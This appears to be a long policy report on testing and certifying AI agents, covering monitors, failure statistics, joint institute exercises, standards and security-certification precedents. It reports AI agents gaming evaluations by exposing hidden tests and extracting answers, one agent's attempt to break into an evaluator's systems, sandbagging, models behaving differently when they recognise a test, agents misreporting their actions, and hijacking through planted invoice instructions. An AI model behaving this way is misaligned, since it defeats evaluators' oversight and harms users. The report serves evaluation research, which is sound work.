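An agent can also behave badly and still produce the right end result. The invoice agent might pay the right sum to the right supplier after opening the payroll file, which it had no reason to read. Evaluators would see this only in the trajectory. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, testers used another language model to label whole trajectories and single actions, then checked this monitor against violations that people had found. Because the monitor still misses some violations,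 AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

Simpler checks, such as asking the model or reading its reasoning, don't work well. When AISI asked models about rule-breaking it had detected, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The transcript isn't always trustworthy either, since METR found faked commands in the Hugging Face case, so the harness should record tool calls in a log the agent can't alter.

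A monitor also raises false alarms. If one run in 1,000 contains a real violation and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real violation. Someone has to read the flagged runs before anyone publishes a violation rate.

### How many runs

An agent that is usually right may still be unlikely to complete a series of tasks without a mistake. If it succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds on all *k* attempts with probability *p*^*k*. An agent that handles 95% of invoices correctly will handle 20 in a row correctly with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. To have a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, it would need to handle about 99.7% of invoices correctly.

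Attackers benefit from repeated attempts. If hidden text in an invoice fools the agent 5% of the time, a fraudster who sends 20 such invoices has a 64% chance of at least one payment. An evaluation should therefore state whether a score is an average or the best of several attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both for one set of ten hacking scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of them.

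Detecting rare failures takes far more runs than most testers make. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. The last column applies that rate to the wholesaler's 2,000 invoices a month.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Bad payments a month |
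|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

Even the last row may not be good enough for a popular model. If its agents make a million runs a day and fail once in 10,000, they will fail 100 times a day. A tester who makes 300 runs has a 3% chance of seeing a failure.

When failures occur, the observed rate is still only an estimate. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 live runs in July, or 8.2%. Wilson's interval, a standard formula for small counts, gives a range of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. In the simulated supply-chain attacks, the rates were 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits these rates is 48, with 14 attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. The ranges would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The ranking would probably hold, but the decimal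 places would not be reliable.

These formulas assume that runs are independent, but agent runs often aren't. Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of 30 invoices that the agent processed ten times each. If it always treats the same invoice the same way, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%. AISI's 122 runs mixed seven models and two simulated networks, and some agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The interval of 4.5% to 14.4% is therefore not a good estimate for any one model, and it is probably too narrow even for the mixture.

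Dependence between failures also matters in deployment. A failure rate of one in 10,000 might mean 100 failures on an average day, or none for months and then many thousands in the week after a bad update. Responders would need to prepare very differently for these two patterns. An average over ordinary inputs also means little against an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures.

The standard should also specify when testing stops. A tester who keeps going until the results look good will bias them. AISI has released a tool, optstop, which makes more runs where the results are uncertain and fewer where the estimates are already precise. This saves money, but the tester should still choose the stopping rule in advance.

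### What to do about cheating

Agents sometimes get a good score by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found a way to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness.

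Sol's cheating kept METR from reliably measuring the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
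| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that estimate has such a wide interval. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. A standard could choose one as the headline figure, but testers should publish all three along with the rate of cheating. That rate may be the most useful result for a buyer worried about agents that ignore limits.

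Cheating is common enough that every evaluation needs such a rule. In AISI's cyber tests, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and Sol at 12.6%. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 11% to 18%, so the order of the three OpenAI models may well be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend towards more cheating in more capable models. It thinks the details of training matter a lot, so developers may have some control over how often their models cheat.

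What counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A programmer who finds an existing fix online has usually done the job well. A test that forbids this measures whether an agent can work out the fix by itself, which is a different skill. If the rules don't cover looking up fixes, a high score could reflect either skill.

### Isolating the test

A test can cause an incident, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. AISI describes an earlier case in which an agent was given a misconfigured challenge that was impossible to solve. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

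A specification should therefore list every outside system the agent can reach and limit the agent's credentials to the test. It should name who watches the runs live and who can stop them. Checking first that each task has a solution would also help. Testers can also measure how strong the isolation is, for example with SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI released in March and which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. OpenAI has called for better standards for testing environments since its models reached the internet in other organisations' tests, and has promised to give outside testers a list of recommended security controls.

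Isolation makes a test less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access in July because a capable human attacker would have it. In the supply-chain test, it simulated the internet instead so that no attack could reach a real project, but the model may detect the simulation.

### What the testers publish

Readers can't judge a result without knowing how the testers made the choices above. They need the versions of the model and harness, the permissions, the budget, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs and how the testers handled doubtful ones. Testers can easily forget to report how many runs did not finish, but success in "every completed run" means much less if half of all runs crashed.

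Testers also need to report every attempt at the test. Suppose an agent must complete 300 runs without a failure to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time. If its vendor could take the test ten times with fresh runs and publish only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to almost 40%. The same rule would also reject a good agent that fails only once in 1,000 runs about a quarter of the time. A better rule might allow a few failures in a much larger number of runs.

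A common evaluation also has to specify who had control over the report. METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on Sol. According to METR, the team reviewed the post for confidential information, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. However, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public material, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This disclosure is unusually candid, and a common standard could require the same of all evaluators.

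The record should also include corrections. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of how it had tested the model's behaviour and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. AISI names this as the main limitation of its supply-chain test, since Astra may have detected signs that its environment was simulated. METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. Models can recognize ordinary coding tasks as tests too. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found that GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, had written "Hidden tests will check new behavior" in its reasoning on one problem.

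Hiding the signs is difficult. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and described the results in April 2026. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

An agent's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test has a pass mark. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of real cases, and passing requires 300 runs without a failure. If it can't tell a test from real work, its chance of passing is about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of the test runs and behaves perfectly in those, its failure rate in the test drops to 0.2% and its chance of passing rises to 55%. A tester could catch this agent with ten times as many runs, but an agent that recognised every test would pass however many runs there were.

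The 29.2% figure could be too high as well as too low, because an agent that takes a simulation for a game may attack targets that it would leave alone if it believed they were real. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

Models might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it. In its work on Sol, METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI could detect the misbehaviour. If later models show far less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

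Testers can reduce the problem by using material from real work, such as old invoices with a few changed details, and by comparing test results with what monitoring finds after deployment. They can also report failures separately for runs in which the model's output mentions that it may be in a test. These steps don't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without any sign of it in its output. For now, a pass is much better evidence about honest mistakes, which an agent makes whether or not it detects that it is being watched, than about actions it might hide.

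### Results that go out of date

A result applies to the version the testers used. An agent's behaviour can change even when the deployer does nothing, as shown by the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. A changed harness, a new tool or a credential that grants wider access can also change how the agent behaves.

Abilities can grow quickly between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time. GPT-6 Astra solved it in a median of 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested within three months of the earlier model's release, needed 15.4. A certificate that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into this network would not have held for GPT-6 Astra.

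A pass should therefore name the exact configuration and lapse when any part of it changes. But repeating the whole evaluation after every update would be expensive, and small repeat tests often miss increases in the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent runs of each version. A vendor that updates its agent every week is unlikely to pay people to review that many runs. It could instead run a small set of tests for the worst failures at each update, repeat the full evaluation at longer intervals, and rely on monitoring in between.

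### Fixed tests or secret ones

Fixed, public tests give every agent the same questions, so buyers can compare products and researchers can follow progress over the years. Outsiders can also check the tasks. OpenAI discovered the faults in SWE-Bench Pro by reading its tasks, hidden tests and reference solutions. The same faults in a secret benchmark might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

Models learn the answers to public tests. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some tasks, and Google's model needed only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without such knowledge. Even if a model hasn't memorized the answers, its developer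 can tune it to a familiar test, and the improvement may not carry over to other work.

OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. This makes memorising harder, but the public has to trust whoever holds the tasks, and there is good reason to be wary when the holder is also the developer. People outside OpenAI can't easily find out why Astra scored 0% for leaving its authorised target on the company's own test when AISI saw so much unsanctioned activity. Changing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare. If an agent's score falls from 97% to 94% on a new set, the agent may have got worse or the new tasks may be harder.

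The best compromise is probably to publish the method and keep some of the tasks secret. For invoice agents, a standards body could publish the scoring rules and 200 sample invoices, and hold back several thousand more for an independent tester. It might replace a third of the hidden invoices every quarter and run the same agent on the old and new sets, to separate a change in difficulty from a change in the agent. It can publish the retired invoices so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

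Tests of hostile input need updating more often than other tests because attackers change their methods. Past incidents are a good source of new tasks, and AISI says they were valuable for its test of Astra. It adds that testers also have to find failures no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this well.

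## Joint tests, standards and audits of agents so far

Several groups have tried to agree on some of these choices so that a test result means the same thing to every reader. Government institutes have tested agents together, standards bodies have begun to write guidance, and independent auditors already check companies against one private standard. The joint tests are the best documented, although their findings concern testing methods more than the safety of particular agents.

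### A joint test in nine languages

An international network of AI safety institutes has existed since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After two earlier joint tests, the network tested agents and published the results on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the US took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

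The institutes assembled 156 tasks for Singapore's strand. Most came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into eight languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the request is harmless, but a file the agent opens contains an instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks are harmless requests that are easy to get wrong, such as emailing someone who shares a name with another contact.

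The agents were two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). Two other models judged the trajectories, as did people who knew the language. The people worked from sheets that left out the models' verdicts to avoid influencing them. The human judges passed Model A on 46% of the tasks on average and Model B on 23%. In the network's previous test, on conversations, pass rates reached about 99%, though the models and topics were different.

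The pass rate combines two different problems, agents that do harm and agents that can't do the job, so Model B did not necessarily behave dangerously in all of the 77% of tasks it failed. When the user's request was harmful, only an outright refusal counted as a pass. When the request was harmless, a refusal counted as a failure, and in tasks with a trap, so did being unable to operate the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

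A higher pass rate does not always mean that an agent is safer. Model B's pass rate on the leak tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute read the trajectories and found many more failed tool calls in Farsi. It concluded that the model was simply worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and it expects agents to become less safe in the language as they become more capable in it.

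The judge models were not reliable enough to replace human reviewers. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of tasks and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. When the judges disagreed with the human reviewers, they were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, they classed the request as harmless. They also sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the human reviewers counted as partial compliance. A judge with this error rate can't establish a difference of a few percentage points between two agents unless its errors affect both equally.

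### What changed the results, and what didn't

In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. The models tried each puzzle ten times, and the testers then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark made by far the largest difference. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no clear effect.

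Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance. That model is Model E in the report's statistical analysis but Model F in its recommendations. Such mistakes are easy to make when several institutes divide up the work, and they are a good reason to publish the underlying data.

The test environments had faults too. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle told the agent to use encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A more capable model might have worked around most of these problems. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to drop results from tasks where such faults repeatedly cause failures.

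Across repeated attempts, Model F sometimes solved and sometimes failed 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles, so a single attempt would often have been misleading about what it could do. The fraud and leak results in Singapore's strand come from a single run for each model and language, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

### Later rounds

The Singapore and Korea institutes then tested whether agents would leak data during routine office work, when nobody was attacking them. The 12 tasks included handling refunds, welcoming new employees and booking flights. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) announced the exercise in January, and Baek, Noh and colleagues published the full account in June as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

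This round corrected several weaknesses of the first. The testers scored correctness and safety separately, with 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Wherever they could, they phrased the criteria as facts, such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email", because a judge model can check this more reliably than whether an email contains "sensitive information". The two institutes also built separate test environments for the same scenarios, to see whether the environment affected the findings. This is a better check than running the same software twice, which would repeat any faults in it.

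None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents often finished the task but opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong people. Reviewers also found cases where an agent's account of its actions did not match what it had done. Another problem was that the model simulating the user sometimes swapped roles with the agent.

CAISI, AISI and the security company Gray Swan tested a different risk, agent hijacking, in which an attacker makes an agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. They ran a red-teaming competition, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and hijacked every model at least once. Each model faced over 19,000 attempts on average, so the wholesaler can't tell from this result how likely a single malicious invoice is to work. The result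 is still worrying for a widely used model, because an attacker who finds one method that works can try it on everyone who uses that model.

Attackers in a competition adapt to each model, which makes the competition more realistic than a fixed test. However, its scores are harder to compare, since one model may have attracted more skilled attackers. A standard could use competitions to find new attacks and then add the successful ones to a fixed set of tests.

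### What the written instruments ask for

Government guidance specifically for agents is still at an early stage. CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative will produce voluntary guidelines. It began by asking for comments on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves. The initiative is a programme for producing standards, so a vendor can't pass or fail it.

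NIST's more concrete guidance is about models. NIST (2026) reported in February that CAISI had released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July. The network's guidance is detailed and practical, but it explicitly excludes agentic evaluations. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and adversarial tests of safeguards, two things the wholesaler most needs. Many of its practices apply to agents too, and for the rest it refers testers to other documents, including METR's example protocol.

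The network left agents out because methods for testing them were unsettled. After the network met in San Diego in December 2025, AISI reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but no settled practice for doing so. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents among the questions still open when members met in Seoul the following July.

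The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force because developers can use it, though it is voluntary, to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. According to the network's guidance, the code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test measures what it claims to within its own setting), external validity (the result holds outside that setting) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). The code covers the model behind the invoice agent, if that model is powerful enough to fall under the chapter, but not the permissions the wholesaler gives the agent.

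Auditors can certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A vendor could be certified without anyone counting its agent's bad payments. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but those rules probably don't cover an agent that pays invoices.

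AIUC-1 is a private standard specifically for AI agents. According to an October 2026 opinion piece in the Observer, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft are among its contributors, independent auditors verify compliance, and insurers are writing policies based on it. No law requires compliance, but a customer can demand it in a contract and an insurer can make it a condition of cover.

| Instrument | What it examines | Evidence it demands | Who checks | Binding? | Status |
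|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent initiative | Security, identity and interoperability of agents | None; it is a programme of work | Nobody | No | Launched February 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Language models on automated benchmarks | None; it advises testers | Nobody | No | Draft released for comment by February 2026 |
| Network guidance | Abilities of models in automated tests | None; it advises testers | Nobody | No | Completed July 2026 |
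| EU code of practice | General-purpose AI models | Valid and reproducible evaluations of the riskiest models | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but linked to binding duties | Published July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Policies, records and risk assessments | Certification bodies | Only by contract | Published 2023 |
| AIUC-1 | Agents | Evidence for an independent audit | Independent auditors | Only by contract or insurance policy | In use by October 2026 |

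Governments have also agreed on some tests outside these standards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. These tests could help the wholesaler judge how dangerous a model might be if someone misused it, but they don't measure how often an agent pays the wrong supplier.

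### The same refusal under two sets of rules

It is too early to say that agents have a shared standard. Even the two tests that Singapore helped to run treat the same behaviour differently. Suppose the wholesaler's agent refuses a harmless request to email a supplier. In the 2025 exercise, that refusal counts as a failure on the safety test. Under the Singapore and Korea rules, it lowers the agent's score for correctness. The testers mark the safety criteria that depend on the email as not applicable and leave them out of the safety score.

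This can change an agent's score substantially. Suppose an agent receives 100 harmless requests, refuses 40 and handles the other 60 safely. Under the 2025 rules, it passes 60% of the time. Under the later rules, its safety score is 100% if all the safety criteria apply only when the agent acts. Because of this risk, Baek and colleagues also tracked how many criteria were not applicable. A vendor that advertised only the 100% would badly mislead its customers, even though the figure is accurate.

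The 2025 test may also pass an agent that the later rules would flag. If the agent pays the right supplier but opens the payroll file along the way, it passes the 2025 test unless the reviewer considers this harmful. The later rules have a category for agents that retrieve more data than the task needs, so a criterion about the payroll file would flag it. Under the US definition, the same behaviour is a control incident only if the agent broke its operator's limits and the breach was significant. The network's guidance on automated tests does not cover this behaviour.

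Some of these differences are deliberate. Separating safety from correctness was an improvement, and a definition for reporting incidents can reasonably be narrower than one for testing. But a buyer can't compare scores from the two tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says that results are hard to compare across deployments and calls for shared reporting standards. Canada's ISED has proposed common principles for what evaluators disclose in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, because norms currently vary between developers, governments and independent testers.

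### How a standard becomes a checked claim

A vendor can announce that its agent follows a standard without anyone checking. Before the wholesaler can rely on this claim, an auditor has to examine the agent against specific requirements. Someone also has to check the auditor, which is called accreditation. Without it, a vendor could simply hire the most lenient auditor. The certificate, like any test result, should cover one exact configuration and have an expiry date, and someone must have the power to withdraw it early after an incident.

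Lawmakers have started to take up parts of this chain, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A legal defence gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it also makes a weak certificate more harmful, because people injured by a certified agent may find it harder to win compensation. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. Enrolment makes it possible to find and exclude a bad auditor, but it doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

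AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions for an auditor's independence. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) list these conditions as adequate access to the model, enough computing power, enough time, and freedom to decide what to test and how to present the results. They argue that these conditions aren't enough if someone else controls the infrastructure and can take it away, since an evaluator who fears losing access may avoid unwelcome findings.

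Adan and colleagues analysed the network's three joint tests and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the test of agents, Kenya designed tasks, translated and annotated data and contributed to the hacking analysis, but there is no record that it ran a model. They accept that this doesn't prove Kenya was unable to repeat the test independently. But it does show that the number of participating countries can't be taken as the number of independent checks. If Singapore's software had contained an error, the institutes that only annotated its output might not have noticed.

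AI companies have promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to embedding evaluators inside their companies. Later that month, the heads of six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that these steps are voluntary, that evaluators have no uniform set of rules, and that they face conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

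An embedded evaluator could see training runs, internal alerts and the agents a company uses for its own work, which an ordinary tester can't. METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack showed how useful this can be. The risk is that the company decides what evaluators may see, how long they may stay and what they may publish. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the essential point. An evaluator with full access to a company's logs may still produce a report that nobody can compare with later ones. Embedded evaluators would also be examining the developer, so the wholesaler would still need someone to test the finished invoice agent.

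Insurance could also support audits. The Observer piece argues that insurers can't price a risk they can't measure, and that cyber insurers got companies to adopt multi-factor authentication by making it a condition of cover. Because insurers pay for the losses they cover, they have good reason to care whether an audit predicts those losses, but much less reason to care about harm their policies exclude. The writer, who advises companies on AI, also warns that every company has reasons to underreport incidents or accept weak standards, and wants the largest buyers to agree on minimum requirements and put them into their contracts. PACT AI, a group launched in the summer of 2026, has begun to bring buyers, insurers and technical experts together around independent verification, but its members have yet to show that they will adopt common requirements.

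### Is it too early for standards?

Many of the measures are poor, and a standard could make them hard to replace. Once a score appears in contracts, insurance policies and laws, vendors will design their agents to achieve it, and changing it will upset everyone who has already passed. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that agents add further sources of variation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that testers who automate scoring may end up measuring whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

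In the 2025 joint test, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, and both models had stopped benefiting before they reached 1 million. A committee might reasonably have written a limit of 2.5 million into a standard based on this result. That limit would probably have hidden GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's longer and harder Zero Energy test, where the median run used almost 30 times as many tokens.

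However, the institutes recommended a procedure rather than a number. They advised testers to try several token limits on a comparable model and set the final one past the point where more tokens stop helping. Under a standard based on that advice, testers would have raised the limit as models improved. The best reply to the objection is therefore to fix the procedure and the reporting early, and leave the tasks, limits and pass marks open to revision. Similarly, under the network's guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison, but prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Testers who use automated scoring should also check it against human judgement on a representative sample.

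Testers can also set pass marks without a universal threshold. Singapore AISI suggests that they identify failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and compare everything else with an earlier version, a similar system or a person doing the same work. For the wholesaler, any payment to an account outside the supplier register could be unacceptable, while the rate of wrong totals would only have to be lower than the clerk's.

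A buyer learns less from a standard that fixes only the procedure than from one that also fixes the tests. A vendor could follow every step, report everything honestly and still sell an agent that fails often, and the buyer would have to read the report to find out. A procedural standard still seems better than waiting, since firms are already connecting agents to their payment systems and vendors will otherwise choose measures that make their own products look good. The case for adding a small set of common tests is strongest for failures that people can define precisely and check in a log, such as a payment to an unregistered account. It is much weaker for deception, or for an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because a poor measure of these could reassure people who ought to be worried.

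## Common tests and certificates in computer security

Buyers of firewalls, smartcards and antivirus software can rarely examine the products themselves, so for decades they have relied on shared tests and certificates. Most of these depend on a product behaving the same way every time until its vendor changes it. AI agents vary from run to run, change when the developer updates the model, and can do more or less damage depending on their permissions, so only some features of the older practices work for them.

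### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The vendor writes a Security Target, which states which parts of the product will be evaluated and what they do. For many types of product, the Security Target must conform to a Protection Profile, a published list of requirements for a category such as network devices. An accredited laboratory sets up the product using the vendor's manual, runs the prescribed tests and searches for known vulnerabilities. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

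More than thirty countries have agreed to recognise Common Criteria certificates, according to Patel's (2026) *SoK*, a former evaluator's study of failed evaluations. The agreement covers products evaluated against a jointly written profile, and otherwise only assurance up to the second of seven levels, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority.

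An evaluator might test a device by offering it one encryption method at a time, and find that it accepts only nine of the twelve listed in its Security Target. Much of the work is presenting the device with things it must refuse, such as a forged credential, and checking that it refuses them for the right reason. Tests of agents need the same check, since an agent can seem safe just because its tool calls fail, as happened in the joint test's Farsi runs.

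*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that evaluations take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager put the usual time at 10 to 18 months and said that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. For *Information Assurance* (2006), GAO, which audits for the US Congress, surveyed 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, and ten complained that the official list lacked the most current versions.

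Updates also cause problems after certification, because the certificate applies to only one version in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, the operator can install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. Vendors can get minor changes approved as maintenance updates without a full evaluation, but Patel says this process moves more slowly than attackers do. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products with known flaws. One left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued.

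It is hard to tell how much the certificates improve security. US officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, but they had not collected data on effectiveness, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. A vendor could also exclude a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 certificates, most of them expired, against the US database of known flaws and found 362 affected products. Products with higher assurance levels had almost as many flaws as the others (a rank correlation of −0.02), but their flaws were somewhat less severe on average (−0.28). The evaluations may partly explain the lower severity, but vendors also tend to seek different levels for different kinds of product.

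The Security Target is probably the most useful part of this system for agents. A vendor of invoice agents would have to list the model version, harness, tools and permissions its claims apply to, so a buyer could see what the vendor had left out. Patel also wants certified devices to have a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration. A harness could run this check every morning and warn the wholesaler if someone had given the agent access to payroll since the test. But if the vendor hosts the agent, the wholesaler has to trust the vendor's report of which model is running.

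The tests themselves transfer poorly to AI agents. A laboratory can check a list of encryption methods one by one, but it has no such list of an agent's behaviours, and Patel says it is unclear what a requirement for a machine-learning component should specify. A single successful refusal is also weak evidence, since an agent that refuses only 95% of the time will usually pass one test. And if an evaluation takes a year and the vendor updates its agent every week, the certificate will apply to a version about fifty updates old.

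Patel discusses two ways to certify software that keeps changing, neither of which is ready for use. An authority could certify the process that produces the software and test occasional samples, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. The second seems more promising for the invoice agent. Ordinary software between the agent and the bank could block any payment to an account outside the supplier register, and a laboratory could test that software in the traditional way. The certificate would stay valid if the agent's model changed, but it would not cover overpayments to registered suppliers.

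### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys. The US and Canada run the validation programme together. A laboratory tests the module and sends a report to government reviewers, who question the laboratory and the vendor before issuing a certificate. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the process can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

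Modules have spent much of that time waiting for review. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, the programme began accepting modules under the current version, FIPS 140-3, in 2022 but had validated only 19 when it announced emergency measures in February 2024. Reviewers then issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These certificates last two years instead of five, as the testing laboratory atsec explains in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024).

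The queue remained long. In a conference talk, Lawlor (2025), who works for another testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and a total of seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would take more than five and a half years, longer than a certificate stays active. Two slow months are a poor basis for a forecast, and the reviewers planned to shorten their checks of simpler modules and eliminate the queue by mid-2026. A vendor's post from May 2026, Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, still describes work on reducing the backlog.

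Software developers don't always wait for validation before they release a product. Geomys, which maintains a cryptographic module for the programming language Go, reported that version 1.26.0 of the module shipped with the language before its validation was complete. The module had already passed the separate tests of its algorithms. Those tests are easy to automate because an encryption algorithm has only one correct output for a given key and input.

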